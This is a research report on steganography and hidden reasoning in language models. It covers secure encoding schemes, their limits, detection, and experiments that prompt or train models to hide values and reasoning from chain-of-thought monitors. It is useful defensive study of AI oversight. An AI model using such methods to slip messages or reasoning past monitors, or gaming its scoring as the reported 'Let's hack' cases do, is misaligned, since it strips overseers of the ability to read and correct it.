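# Hidden information channels in the activations and outputs of language models

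## What a hidden channel is and where a language model could have one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with tools. Nobody can yet predict everything such a model will do, so people check on it, mostly by reading its answers, the log of its actions and, with recent models, the working it writes out before it answers. The overseer is whoever does this checking, whether a person or another program. A monitor is an automated overseer, usually a second model or a classifier that flags suspicious material. A hidden channel is any path that carries information from a model to a receiver without the overseer being able to read it.

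A language model could have a hidden channel in its text or in its internal computation. A paragraph that looks innocent might carry a second message, and most of the computation inside the model is never expressed in words. Both channels are possible because of how a model generates sentences.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a punctuation mark. A typical model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over "sunny", "cold", "lovely" and many other tokens after "The weather today is". A separate step, called sampling, draws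 one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process repeats several hundred times to produce a page of output.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which changes it. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's activation at the last position. At every position, a layer can also use what the model computed at that same layer for earlier tokens, which the system keeps in a memory store called the key-value cache.

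In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it cannot move back down. If the model works something out at layer 40 of one token, layer 3 of the next token has no access to it, because the store for layer 3 holds only what the model had computed by that layer. To get the result to the lower layers, the model has to write it as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

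A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and it serves as working memory in this sense. Early models produced one when a user asked them to think aloud. Newer "reasoning models" learn to produce one through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they also learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

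### The prisoners' problem

The standard way to think about hidden messages is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and published the following year. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but only letters that the warden can read and that look harmless. An obvious cipher would end the correspondence, so the prisoners need to hide their plans in letters that look like ordinary news to the warden but that the recipient can decode.

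Cryptography hides what a message says, while steganography hides the existence of the message inside innocent-looking content called the cover text. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that Simmons used the prison example as a cover story to get academics to look at a problem in nuclear arms control that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted sensors in the other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each had to ask what else the other's equipment might secretly send with the permitted data. This problem is arguably closer to the case of a language model than the prison is, because everyone wants the transmission and the worry is that it also carries hidden information.

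When a language model writes a passage, the model is the sender and the overseer is the warden. The receiver is either the same model, when it later reads the passage as input, or a separately running copy or different model that gets the passage as a message.

The comparison with Simmons's prisoners is imperfect because they have to share a code. A later run of a model uses the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), so it might follow the same private convention without any prior agreement. But an overseer who has the weights can also run the same model on the same text. Anderson and Petitcolas adopt the assumption from cryptography that the warden knows the method, so all the security has to come from a secret key that the sender and receiver share. With such a key, some schemes can be proven undetectable to any reader. It is much less clear where a model would keep a key that its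 own developer could not find.

### Present, but not readable

An encrypted file on a stolen laptop contains all the information in the original document. Someone with the key can recover it, but the thief sees only noise. Most of what follows depends on this difference between information being present and being readable.

A developer can record every number in a model's activations exactly, at every layer and for every token, but has no reliable way to turn those numbers into statements about what they represent. One difficulty is superposition. A feature is a direction that stands for one concept or variable, and a model can store more features than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Because of this overlap, nobody can read off one meaning per number. Researchers have partial remedies. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict one chosen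 property, such as whether a statement is false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions, in the hope that each entry means something a person can name.

Text can also contain a hidden channel, even though the overseer can read every word, because the choice of one word over another can carry information. This information is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose "begin" and "start" would work equally well in a sentence. If the sender and receiver have agreed that "begin" means yes and "start" means no, the choice between them carries one bit, and the overseer sees a normal sentence either way. Ten such choices carry ten bits, enough to pick out one message from $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

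More generally, a free choice among $k$ equally good options carries $\log_2 k$ bits. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can therefore never carry more than about 16.6 bits, and in ordinary prose it carries far less, because most tokens in the vocabulary would make nonsense at any given point. Uneven options also cost capacity. If a model normally writes "begin" nine times out of ten, a sender who wants to keep to that proportion gets on average only

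$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

from the choice. Where only one continuation is plausible, as after "The capital of France is", there is next to nothing to use.

Postal censors knew that a choice between synonyms could carry a hidden message long before anyone quantified this. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", in case the wording was a signal. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

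### Five ways for reasoning to go unread

Unreadable content comes in several forms, and a small puzzle can illustrate the differences. A lamp is initially off, and each instruction in a list is either to press the switch or to leave it alone. The task is to work out whether the lamp is on at the end.

In *steganographic messaging*, the model already has the answer and only needs to hide it in its output, which it doesn't use for calculation. For example, its prompt might say that a lamp is on. The model then writes a short guide to Lisbon that opens with a church rather than a café, and another instance that knows the convention reads this as "on".

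In *encoded reasoning*, the model calculates in a code but doesn't disguise it. It goes through the list of instructions and writes a nonsense word after each one, "zib" for on and "tor" for off, using the previous word to work out the next. An overseer who reads "tor zib zib tor" cannot follow the reasoning but can easily see that something is odd.

*Steganographic reasoning* requires both skills at once. The model uses the guide to Lisbon as a scratchpad, which the overseer reads as ordinary travel writing. Each stop on the tour records the state of the lamp after one more instruction, with a church for on and a café for off, and the model looks back at the previous stop to choose the next one.

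*Latent reasoning* leaves no text to inspect. The model reads the list, tracks the switch in its activations, and immediately answers "on".

An *unfaithful explanation* is a more ordinary failing, in which the reasoning a model writes is not what produced its answer. For example, a user accidentally reveals that "on" is the expected answer, and the model answers "on" for that reason, but first writes out a count of switch presses as if it had used the count to get the answer. The explanation is readable and has nothing encoded in it.

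*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes between messaging, encoded reasoning, steganographic reasoning and unfaithfulness. These distinctions are useful because evidence of one ability is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a model that can hide a given value in a travel guide may not be able to carry out a hidden calculation in that text.

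A correct answer also doesn't show that the model relied on what it wrote. A transformer can count switch presses in parallel across the tokens of the list without writing anything down, so a model might solve the lamp puzzle in its activations and then put the results in the tour, which would be messaging. Schulz and colleagues therefore also use a harder puzzle, a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed size can follow the ball in its activations for only a limited number of moves, so in a long enough game it has to write the position down. They also test directly whether the model uses the text, by corrupting one value in the written trace and checking whether the error carries forward. If the model recovers the true position anyway, it was not relying on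 the text at that point.

Papers use these terms differently. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that passes information to its own later reasoning through encoded messages in its chain of thought. They require the text to be "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it for the task, and they call the result steganographic. Schulz and colleagues classify the same experiments as encoded reasoning because the text was not made to look innocuous. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses "invisible reasoning" for latent reasoning, the computation in a model's internal representations. This report uses each term in the sense it has in the lamp example, even where a cited work uses a different word.

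### Why overseers need the text to carry the reasoning

Developers now routinely monitor language models by reading the text they produce. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): one frontier model reviews both another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company applies this monitoring to all internal work in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, including the model's chains of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or release. Those arguments have so far relied partly on the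 chain of thought.

There is good reason for this reliance. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring or sabotage a task have often said so in their reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues cite work in which monitors that read the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only actions. They give two explanations. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which is useful but fragile, since training or an awareness of being watched could remove the tendency. Second, on hard enough tasks they must write it out, because information flows only one way through the layers.

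The second explanation supports a much stronger safety argument. If a dangerous plan needs long reasoning, and long reasoning has to appear in the text, then a chain of thought with no trace of the plan is evidence that there is no plan. Korbak and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this argument, that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can by default understand what it writes there. Encoded and steganographic reasoning would both make the second assumption false. An overseer who sees the gibberish of encoded reasoning can refuse to trust the model, whereas steganographic reasoning falsely reassures the overseer. Schulz and colleagues therefore treat steganographic reasoning as essentially the one thing this argument has to rule out.

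As of September 2026 they knew of no case in a production model, and OpenAI reported no evidence of it in GPT-6 Astra. How reassuring that is depends on how people looked. A successful disguise is hard to notice in everyday use, so tests in which the experimenters set the hidden task themselves, and know what to look for, are much stronger evidence than an absence of sightings.

Latent reasoning weakens the first part, because the threshold for "sufficiently difficult" rises as models manage more without writing. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve with no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Pachocki finds that such unwritten reasoning improves as the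 underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture also improve it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of one such change, "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking outside the chain of thought.

Someone reading a model's chain of thought could miss harmful behavior even if the text were perfectly legible. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and that on a hard task a model could write out the harmless steps and do the incriminating ones in its activations.

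## How text can carry a message that no reader can detect

A language model's sampler is the program that draws each token, using random numbers. The finished text doesn't show where those numbers came from. If the sampler takes its numbers from an encrypted message instead, it produces text that the model could just as easily have produced with random numbers. A receiver who can repeat the calculation can recover the numbers from the tokens and then decrypt the message.

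### Entropy measures the room for a message

The usual measure of how much a token can carry is the entropy of the model's choice. If the $i$-th candidate has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The 0.47 bits from the uneven choice between "begin" and "start" was an entropy in this sense.

Suppose a model is writing a travel guide and has reached "The tour starts at the". It gives "church" a probability of 1/2 and "café" and "market" 1/4 each, so the entropy of the next word is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ bits. The sender first encrypts the message, which makes its bits look like fair coin tosses. The sampler then writes "church" if the next bit is 0, "café" if the next two bits are 10, and "market" if they are 11. Fair coin tosses start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time and with 11 a quarter of the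 time, so each word appears exactly as often as it would without a message. A receiver who knows the rule can read "café" as 10.

"Church" carries one bit and the other two words carry two bits each, so the average is 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy. No statistical test on the text can reveal the message, because text with a message and text without one have the same statistics. This is true only if the message is encrypted, because plain English in binary has patterns that would show up in the guide, for example as the word "church" appearing too often.

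Real probabilities are rarely such neat fractions. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) handles this by running arithmetic coding, a standard data compression method, in reverse. Compression turns text with known probabilities into bits that look random, so running it in reverse turns random-looking bits into text that follows those probabilities. The match is approximate because a computer can divide the range of probabilities only with limited precision.

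Fleshman's *STEALTH* (2026) used this method with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to hide 256-bit messages in comments on news articles, at 0.95 to 0.99 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token page holds about 60 characters of plain text, enough for a password or a short instruction. Newer models may hide fewer bits per token. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes low-entropy choices as common in language models, and *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports a trend towards lower entropy.

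### Cachin's measure of security

Most schemes change the statistics of the text at least a little, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a way to measure how much. Cachin treats the warden as a statistician who sees a text and has to choose between two explanations. Either it came from the distribution of innocent text, $P_C$, or it came from the distribution of text with a message inside, $P_S$. The measure is the relative entropy between the two, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

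$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts $x$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a scheme with a value of zero perfectly secure, because its warden does no better than someone who guesses without looking at the text.

Small departures from zero add up. Suppose a greedier sender uses "church", "café" and "market" equally often. This yields $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits per choice instead of 1.5, and the relative entropy is now

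$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/3} \approx 0.085 \text{ bits}.$$

The sender has gained 0.085 bits of capacity and revealed 0.085 bits of evidence. The two numbers must be equal here because any distribution's entropy and its relative entropy to the uniform distribution add up to the logarithm of the number of options.

The warden can learn almost nothing from a single choice. But over a long run of $n$ independent choices, a warden with a fixed false alarm rate will miss the message with a probability that shrinks roughly as $2^{-nD}$, according to Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics. After 1,000 choices, the warden can detect the message just by counting, since an innocent author would have written "church" about 500 times and the greedy sender about 333.

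The security depends on $P_C$ accurately describing innocent text. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is indistinguishable from random bits. Such a message is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send each other random bits, but a warden would not allow that.

### A warden with limited computing power

Perfect security holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, ask for less, namely that no warden with realistic resources can tell the difference. They define this through a game. The warden first collects as many samples of innocent text as they like. They then get access to a machine that is either the real encoder or a source of innocent text, and they may even choose the messages it is supposed to hide. At the end they say which machine they think it was.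 The warden's advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{encoder}] - \Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{innocent source}]\bigr|.$$

A scheme is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning that for every constant $c$, the advantage is below $1/k^c$ once the key length $k$ is large enough.

In the basic construction, the sender draws a block of innocent text and applies a function, which depends on the secret key, that turns the block into a 0 or a 1. If the result is the bit the sender wants to send, they send the block. Otherwise, they draw a second block and send it whichever bit it gives. A bit gets through correctly a little over 5/8 of the time, and an error-correcting code makes up for the failures. The only requirement on the text is that every possible block has a probability below 1/2.

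The sender only needs to be able to draw samples, not to know their probabilities. Hopper and colleagues admit that the weakest part of their construction is the "perfect oracle", a source that can go back to the same point and draw again independently. People can't really write a letter twice as if for the first time, but anyone who runs a language model can give it the same context again and take a fresh sample.

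Secure steganography provably exists if and only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. An efficient detector that caught every scheme would therefore show that one-way functions don't exist. Few cryptographers expect that, so it seems safe to assume overseers will never have a universal detector that works on text alone.

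### Perfect security by coupling

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, returned to Cachin's stricter standard and worked out exactly which schemes meet it. Their answer uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has both of them as its totals. The rule for the travel guide is one, and written out for two encrypted bits at a time it looks like this:

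| Encrypted bits | church | café | market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The table's row totals are the probabilities of random bits, and its column totals are the model's own probabilities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a table with these totals.

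Many tables have the right totals, and most of them waste capacity. For example, the sender could ignore the message and draw a word at random, so that every row reads 1/8, 1/16, 1/16. This is perfectly secure and completely useless. The information that the word $S$ gives about the encrypted bits $X$ is

$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S).$$

The totals fix the first two terms, so the sender can send more information only by lowering the joint entropy $H(X,S)$. The table above sends $2 + 1.5 - 2 = 1.5$ bits, and the useless version sends $2 + 1.5 - 3.5 = 0$. A perfectly secure scheme therefore sends the most information when it uses a minimum entropy coupling, the joint distribution with the lowest entropy for the given totals.

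Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. For longer messages, the method repeats the coupling at every token. It tracks what the receiver could already infer about each block of the message and works next on the block that is still most uncertain. In tests with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods, including arithmetic coding, had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. With the largest block size tested, the new method also encoded more information than they did in text, speech and images, but the coupling then took about ten times as long as running the model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) identifies this computing time as the main obstacle to using the method with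 a full vocabulary.

### What the proofs assume and a model usually lacks

The proofs are sound, but they concern a sender with equipment that a language model doesn't normally have.

The most important piece is control of the sampler. In all the schemes above, the program that picks the tokens hides the message, and the model only supplies probabilities. Normally, the developer controls this program, and it uses random numbers to pick the tokens. The model can influence whether a word such as "café" is picked only through the word's probability, and to be sure of the result it has to push that probability close to 1. An overseer who has the weights can run the model on the same passage and see that it was unusually certain about a choice that ordinary prose leaves open. This wouldn't prove that there is a message, since models can be certain for many innocent reasons, but the perfect schemes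 don't leave such a trace.

This protection is weaker if the model can run programs. An agent with access to a second model could in principle run one of these schemes as ordinary software. It might not need the second model's probabilities. Pang and Bai's *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a scheme that needs only an interface that accepts a seed, the number that determines the sampler's random draws. However, the agent's log of actions, which overseers also read, would record these steps.

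The sender and receiver also need a secret key, and a model has no obvious place to hide one from its developer. Training might leave something in the weights that works as a key but that nobody would recognise among billions of numbers. That would be security through obscurity, which none of the proofs cover.

Finally, the receiver must be able to reproduce the sender's probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the receiver needs the same model and the same prompt. A later copy of the model may well see the passage without the instructions and conversation that came before it. Even with the right context, the receiver can split the text into tokens differently from the sender. If the sender wrote "hel" and then "lo", the receiver may read the single token "hello", and its probabilities will then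 stop matching the sender's. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such errors ruined 5% to 10% of 128-bit messages, depending on the model.

### Where practice falls short of the proofs

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the terms are added, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders. Fleshman tested how this affects two established schemes for hiding messages, arithmetic coding and the provably secure Discop. A receiver who repeated the sender's computation step by step recovered every message on the same type of GPU but none on a different type, even with the same model and settings. The two GPUs never produced exactly the same probabilities at any token position. The differences were small, around 1% of the probability per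 token, but these schemes decode each token using the previous ones, so an error in one token corrupts the decoding of all later ones.

Decoding also failed when the receiver used the same hardware but processed the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. Between 0% and 1.5% of messages survived. Language models normally read input text in a single pass, so a later instance that tried to decode its predecessor's text this way would usually fail, even with the key.

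Overseers should not count on this mismatch as a defence. Higher-precision arithmetic on both sides solved the problem on the hardware that Fleshman tested, but it was slow, and with enough text the output could be distinguished from the model's normal output. Fleshman also presents a scheme that tolerates the mismatch, and it recovered every message even when the receiver used a different model.

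Rounding can also reveal a sender. Some schemes divide the range from 0 to 1 into a limited number of steps, so tokens less probable than one step never appear or appear at the wrong rate. Fleshman applied a test by Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) that counts extremely rare tokens and compares the count with the number the model's probabilities predict. With about 880,000 tokens of each kind of text, the test easily detected arithmetic coding at 12-bit precision and, for the very rarest tokens, at 16-bit precision. The result at 32 bits was borderline.

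The same test also flagged text with no hidden message. The default sampler in a widely used software library also rounds, so it too produces too few of the rarest tokens. The overseer has therefore detected a real deviation from the model's exact probabilities, but not a message. A fair comparison would need text from the sampler that the developer uses, including its rounding errors.

Detectors that have access to the text but not the model do much worse. Fleshman trained a text classifier to separate the output of the crude 12-bit scheme from honest samples. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random text with a message above a random text without one, was between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Statistics from the sender's own model raised this to at most 0.67. More data might help, since the classifiers were trained on only 200 texts of each kind, but they did this poorly even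 on a scheme with known flaws. Yan and colleagues count 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods in the literature, and find that researchers have not yet adapted most of the detectors to large language models.

### Undetectable does not mean indestructible

A clean result from a text detector is therefore weak evidence against a sender who has a key and controls the sampler. But a hidden message might still not reach its receiver. The proofs of Cachin and of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume a passive warden, who reads the text and passes it on unchanged. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who can alter messages freely can replace each one with a new sample from the innocent source. This destroys any hidden content without the warden having to detect it, which is why rewriting a model's text before anyone else reads it is appealing.

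Hopper and colleagues also prove that a hidden message can survive if the warden can alter only a limited part of each text. For example, a warden who has to leave most phrases intact might fail to remove the message.

### Nobody can certify a sample of innocent reasoning

Cachin's measure and the classical detectors all compare two distributions, directly or indirectly. To notice a departure from innocent text, an overseer needs to know what innocent text looks like. The overseer can learn this fairly easily when a person hides messages with an outside program and an ordinary model, because the overseer can run the model and collect as much innocent text as they want.

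Comparing a text with ordinary samples from a model doesn't work when the model itself may be hiding information. Suppose an overseer checks a model's chain of thought against a thousand more samples from the same model. If the model habitually hides something in its reasoning, the comparison samples will contain it too. The relative entropy between the model's output distribution and itself is zero, whatever the outputs contain.

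Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the problem circular, because collecting benign reasoning requires already being able to recognise it. They add that normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods, so a sample from another, trusted model would not solve the problem. A sample from an earlier version of the same model has a similar weakness. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) notes that standard detection looks for a shift in the distribution of the text, which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) causes whether or not the text hides a message.

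Without a sample of innocent text for comparison, overseers tend to check whether a text looks strange to another model. Anwar and colleagues object that this test can both flag harmless text and miss hidden messages. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used odd words in its chain of thought, and they say it is unclear whether this was encoded reasoning or a harmless habit. A perfectly secure message looks like any other text. They therefore propose to define steganography by who can use a text, which requires no innocent sample.

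## What models can hide when they are asked or trained to

A language model normally has no control over its own sampler, so it can't use the undetectable schemes that a separate program could run. It has to hide information through what it writes. Researchers measure how well models do this by asking or training them to do it. Passing on a value the model already has and reasoning in a small code are both fairly easy, but reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else is much harder.

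### Passing on a known value

In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 28 models to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and to encode a sequence of numbers as an acrostic in the answer. The code changed from trial to trial. Many models scored close to zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits, 79% with eight digits and 29% with sixteen. Random guessing would get each digit right about 6% of the time.

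Most of that drop came from longer numbers, which the model had to split across several sentences. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 encoded every eight-digit sequence perfectly. Karpov also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the answers without telling it the code. It missed at least 88% of the encoded answers from each of the three frontier models in this part of the study, in every condition.

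Counting from 1 to 8 requires almost no calculation because the prompt already determines the whole sequence. These results are therefore evidence that models can send hidden messages, but they provide little evidence about hidden reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues tested hidden messaging with schemes that mostly use a text's formatting and leave its meaning alone. The prompt gave the model ten values to hide, each with five possibilities, or $10 \log_2 5 \approx 23$ bits in total. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right with one of these schemes. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, didn't know the scheme. It rated how suspicious the text looked on a scale from 1 to 10 and gave these answers 1.2 on average, about the same as ordinary text. A monitor with a description of the scheme could have decoded the values.

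Some models scored low because they refused the task, not because they were unable to do it. GPT-5.2 refused in roughly half of Karpov's trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the acrostic altogether. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined to help with hidden encoding but then produced part of the encoding.

It isn't clear that the skill is improving quickly. Average accuracy on Karpov's counting task rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4 to 55% with Opus 4.5. But in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden messages (92% for both) and barely better at writing them (75% versus 74%). Between the same two models, accuracy on competition mathematics without written working nearly doubled, from 39% to 77%.

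### Reasoning in an unreadable code

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested how well ten models could reason in 28 ciphers. Karpov describes the outcome as strong evidence that current models reason less accurately in any nontrivial cipher.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports a similar failure with ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. None of the open-weight models in the study could reason coherently in ROT-13 when prompted. But after fine-tuning on ROT-13 reasoning text, a model with 70 billion parameters could answer multi-step questions. It identified the right person in its encoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

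Schulz and colleagues gave models a much smaller code, with one arbitrary word for each possible state of a puzzle, such as "zib" and "tor" for the states of a lamp. When models were prompted to use the code without being trained on it, only GPT-5.5 did better with it than with no written working. But a 35-billion-parameter model learned the code within a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning, and every model the team fine-tuned learned it within 200 steps.

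The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ so much in size. A cipher has to encode a whole argument in words and numbers, while the puzzle needs at most five code words. So models can readily learn to keep a simple tally in code, but nobody has shown that they can do hard mathematics that way.

### A hidden calculation has to beat no calculation

A model might solve a hidden problem in its activations without relying on the text it writes. To test for this, experimenters compare how accurate the model is when it writes text first and when it answers immediately.

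Karpov added a stricter baseline in which the model writes 400 full stops before its answer. Each token gives the model another pass through its layers, so even meaningless text might provide some extra computation. If hidden reasoning does no better than full stops, the hidden content is contributing nothing.

Karpov tested arithmetic, equations and mazes, setting the difficulty separately for each model and keeping only problems that the model solved with ordinary written reasoning but not without it. Five models then had to solve them while hiding their reasoning in an answer to an unrelated question. The two baselines were writing full stops and answering immediately. The share of cases in which hidden reasoning succeeded and both baselines failed was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type. In the pooled comparisons, hidden reasoning did worse than full stops and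 at best as well as immediate answers. Models that answered correctly tended to alert the monitor, and those that avoided detection did so by not working on the problem.

The full-stop baseline may become harder for a hidden scratchpad to beat in newer models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that 500 filler tokens in the prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

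### An early positive result and its replication

Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found that frontier models could pass hidden messages and reported a small sign of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track a changing orientation while writing about something else. It was right 72.1% of the time with no encoding and about 75.5% of the time when the prompt asked it to record the steps using either of two subtle schemes, one based on letters and one on word counts.

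Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate this gain with seven models of similar ability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the encoding instructions also restated and partly explained the puzzle, which the baseline prompt did not. When they added the same explanation to the baseline, without asking the models to encode anything, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. The word-count scheme then no longer had any advantage.

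The letter scheme kept a small advantage in two models, and in a larger rerun the advantage was still 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano. This advantage does not appear to come from steganographic reasoning, because the text's supposed record of the steps was no more accurate than chance, and answers with a better record were no more likely to be correct.

Schulz and colleagues then checked whether the model did better just because it wrote more before answering. On the longest sequences, they asked Qwen3-235B for a natural answer followed by the result, without mentioning encoding. It scored 48.6%, compared with 49.9% for the improved baseline and 58.3% for the letter scheme, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain. Their best guess, which they haven't tested, is that the encoding instruction makes the model go through the puzzle one move at a time even though it never writes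 the moves down.

### A puzzle with no shortcut

The lamp puzzle is a poor test of hidden reasoning because a model can take a shortcut by counting the presses in parallel. Schulz and colleagues also use a running total that resets to zero whenever it reaches 3, and the same shortcut works for that task.

The shell game has five cups, in positions 0 to 4, and two moves. "Rotate" moves every cup up one position, with the last cup going to position 0. "Double-swap" swaps the cups in positions 0 and 1 and the cups in positions 3 and 4. A ball that starts at 0 returns to 0 after a rotation and then a double-swap, but ends at 2 if the order is reversed, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough to find the ball.

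Some puzzles in which the order matters still have shortcuts, because they break down into a few stages of counting. This one does not, because its moves generate the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, a group called $A_5$, which is the smallest that can't be broken down this way.

A good enough model might still follow ten moves in its activations, so Schulz and colleagues also compare each model with its own immediate answers.

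### Three ways of getting the behaviour

Schulz and colleagues adapted their definition of steganographic reasoning from Roger and Greenblatt. They tested for this reasoning in the model's answer, with the chain of thought switched off. Each model had to answer an ordinary question while keeping a record of the puzzle in the answer, then state the puzzle's result on a final line. The monitor didn't see that line. In the messaging test, the prompt supplied the values. The encoded reasoning test gave the model only the puzzle and the code, without an ordinary question.

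The team tested *in-context learning* by giving eight frontier models a scheme and two worked examples, with no training. Accuracy stayed near 100% at all ten positions in messaging, but in steganographic reasoning the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses. On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately. More examples didn't help GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight, and neither did letting the models design their own schemes.

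*Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for good attempts. The team trained Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, on five steps of the lamp puzzle. Apart from a small bonus for correct layout, the reward was

$$R = a\left(1 - \frac{s-1}{10}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of values that a program could decode correctly and $s$ is the monitor's suspicion score. A perfect record earned 1 if the text looked innocent and only 0.1 if it was blatant.

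Under this reward, the model learned messaging in about a hundred steps. Its accuracy in steganographic reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps, even though the text had long since stopped looking suspicious. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%, and Qwen's accuracy was near chance from the third value onwards. When the model could invent its own scheme, it reached 99% in messaging but stayed between 54% and 59% in steganographic reasoning, where guessing gives 50%.

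A failure under reinforcement learning can mean that the model never stumbled on the right behaviour, so there was nothing to reward. *Supervised fine-tuning* removes this problem by training the model directly on correct examples. The team fine-tuned six models on nine-step puzzles and counted the training steps each needed to get 95% of the hidden values right:

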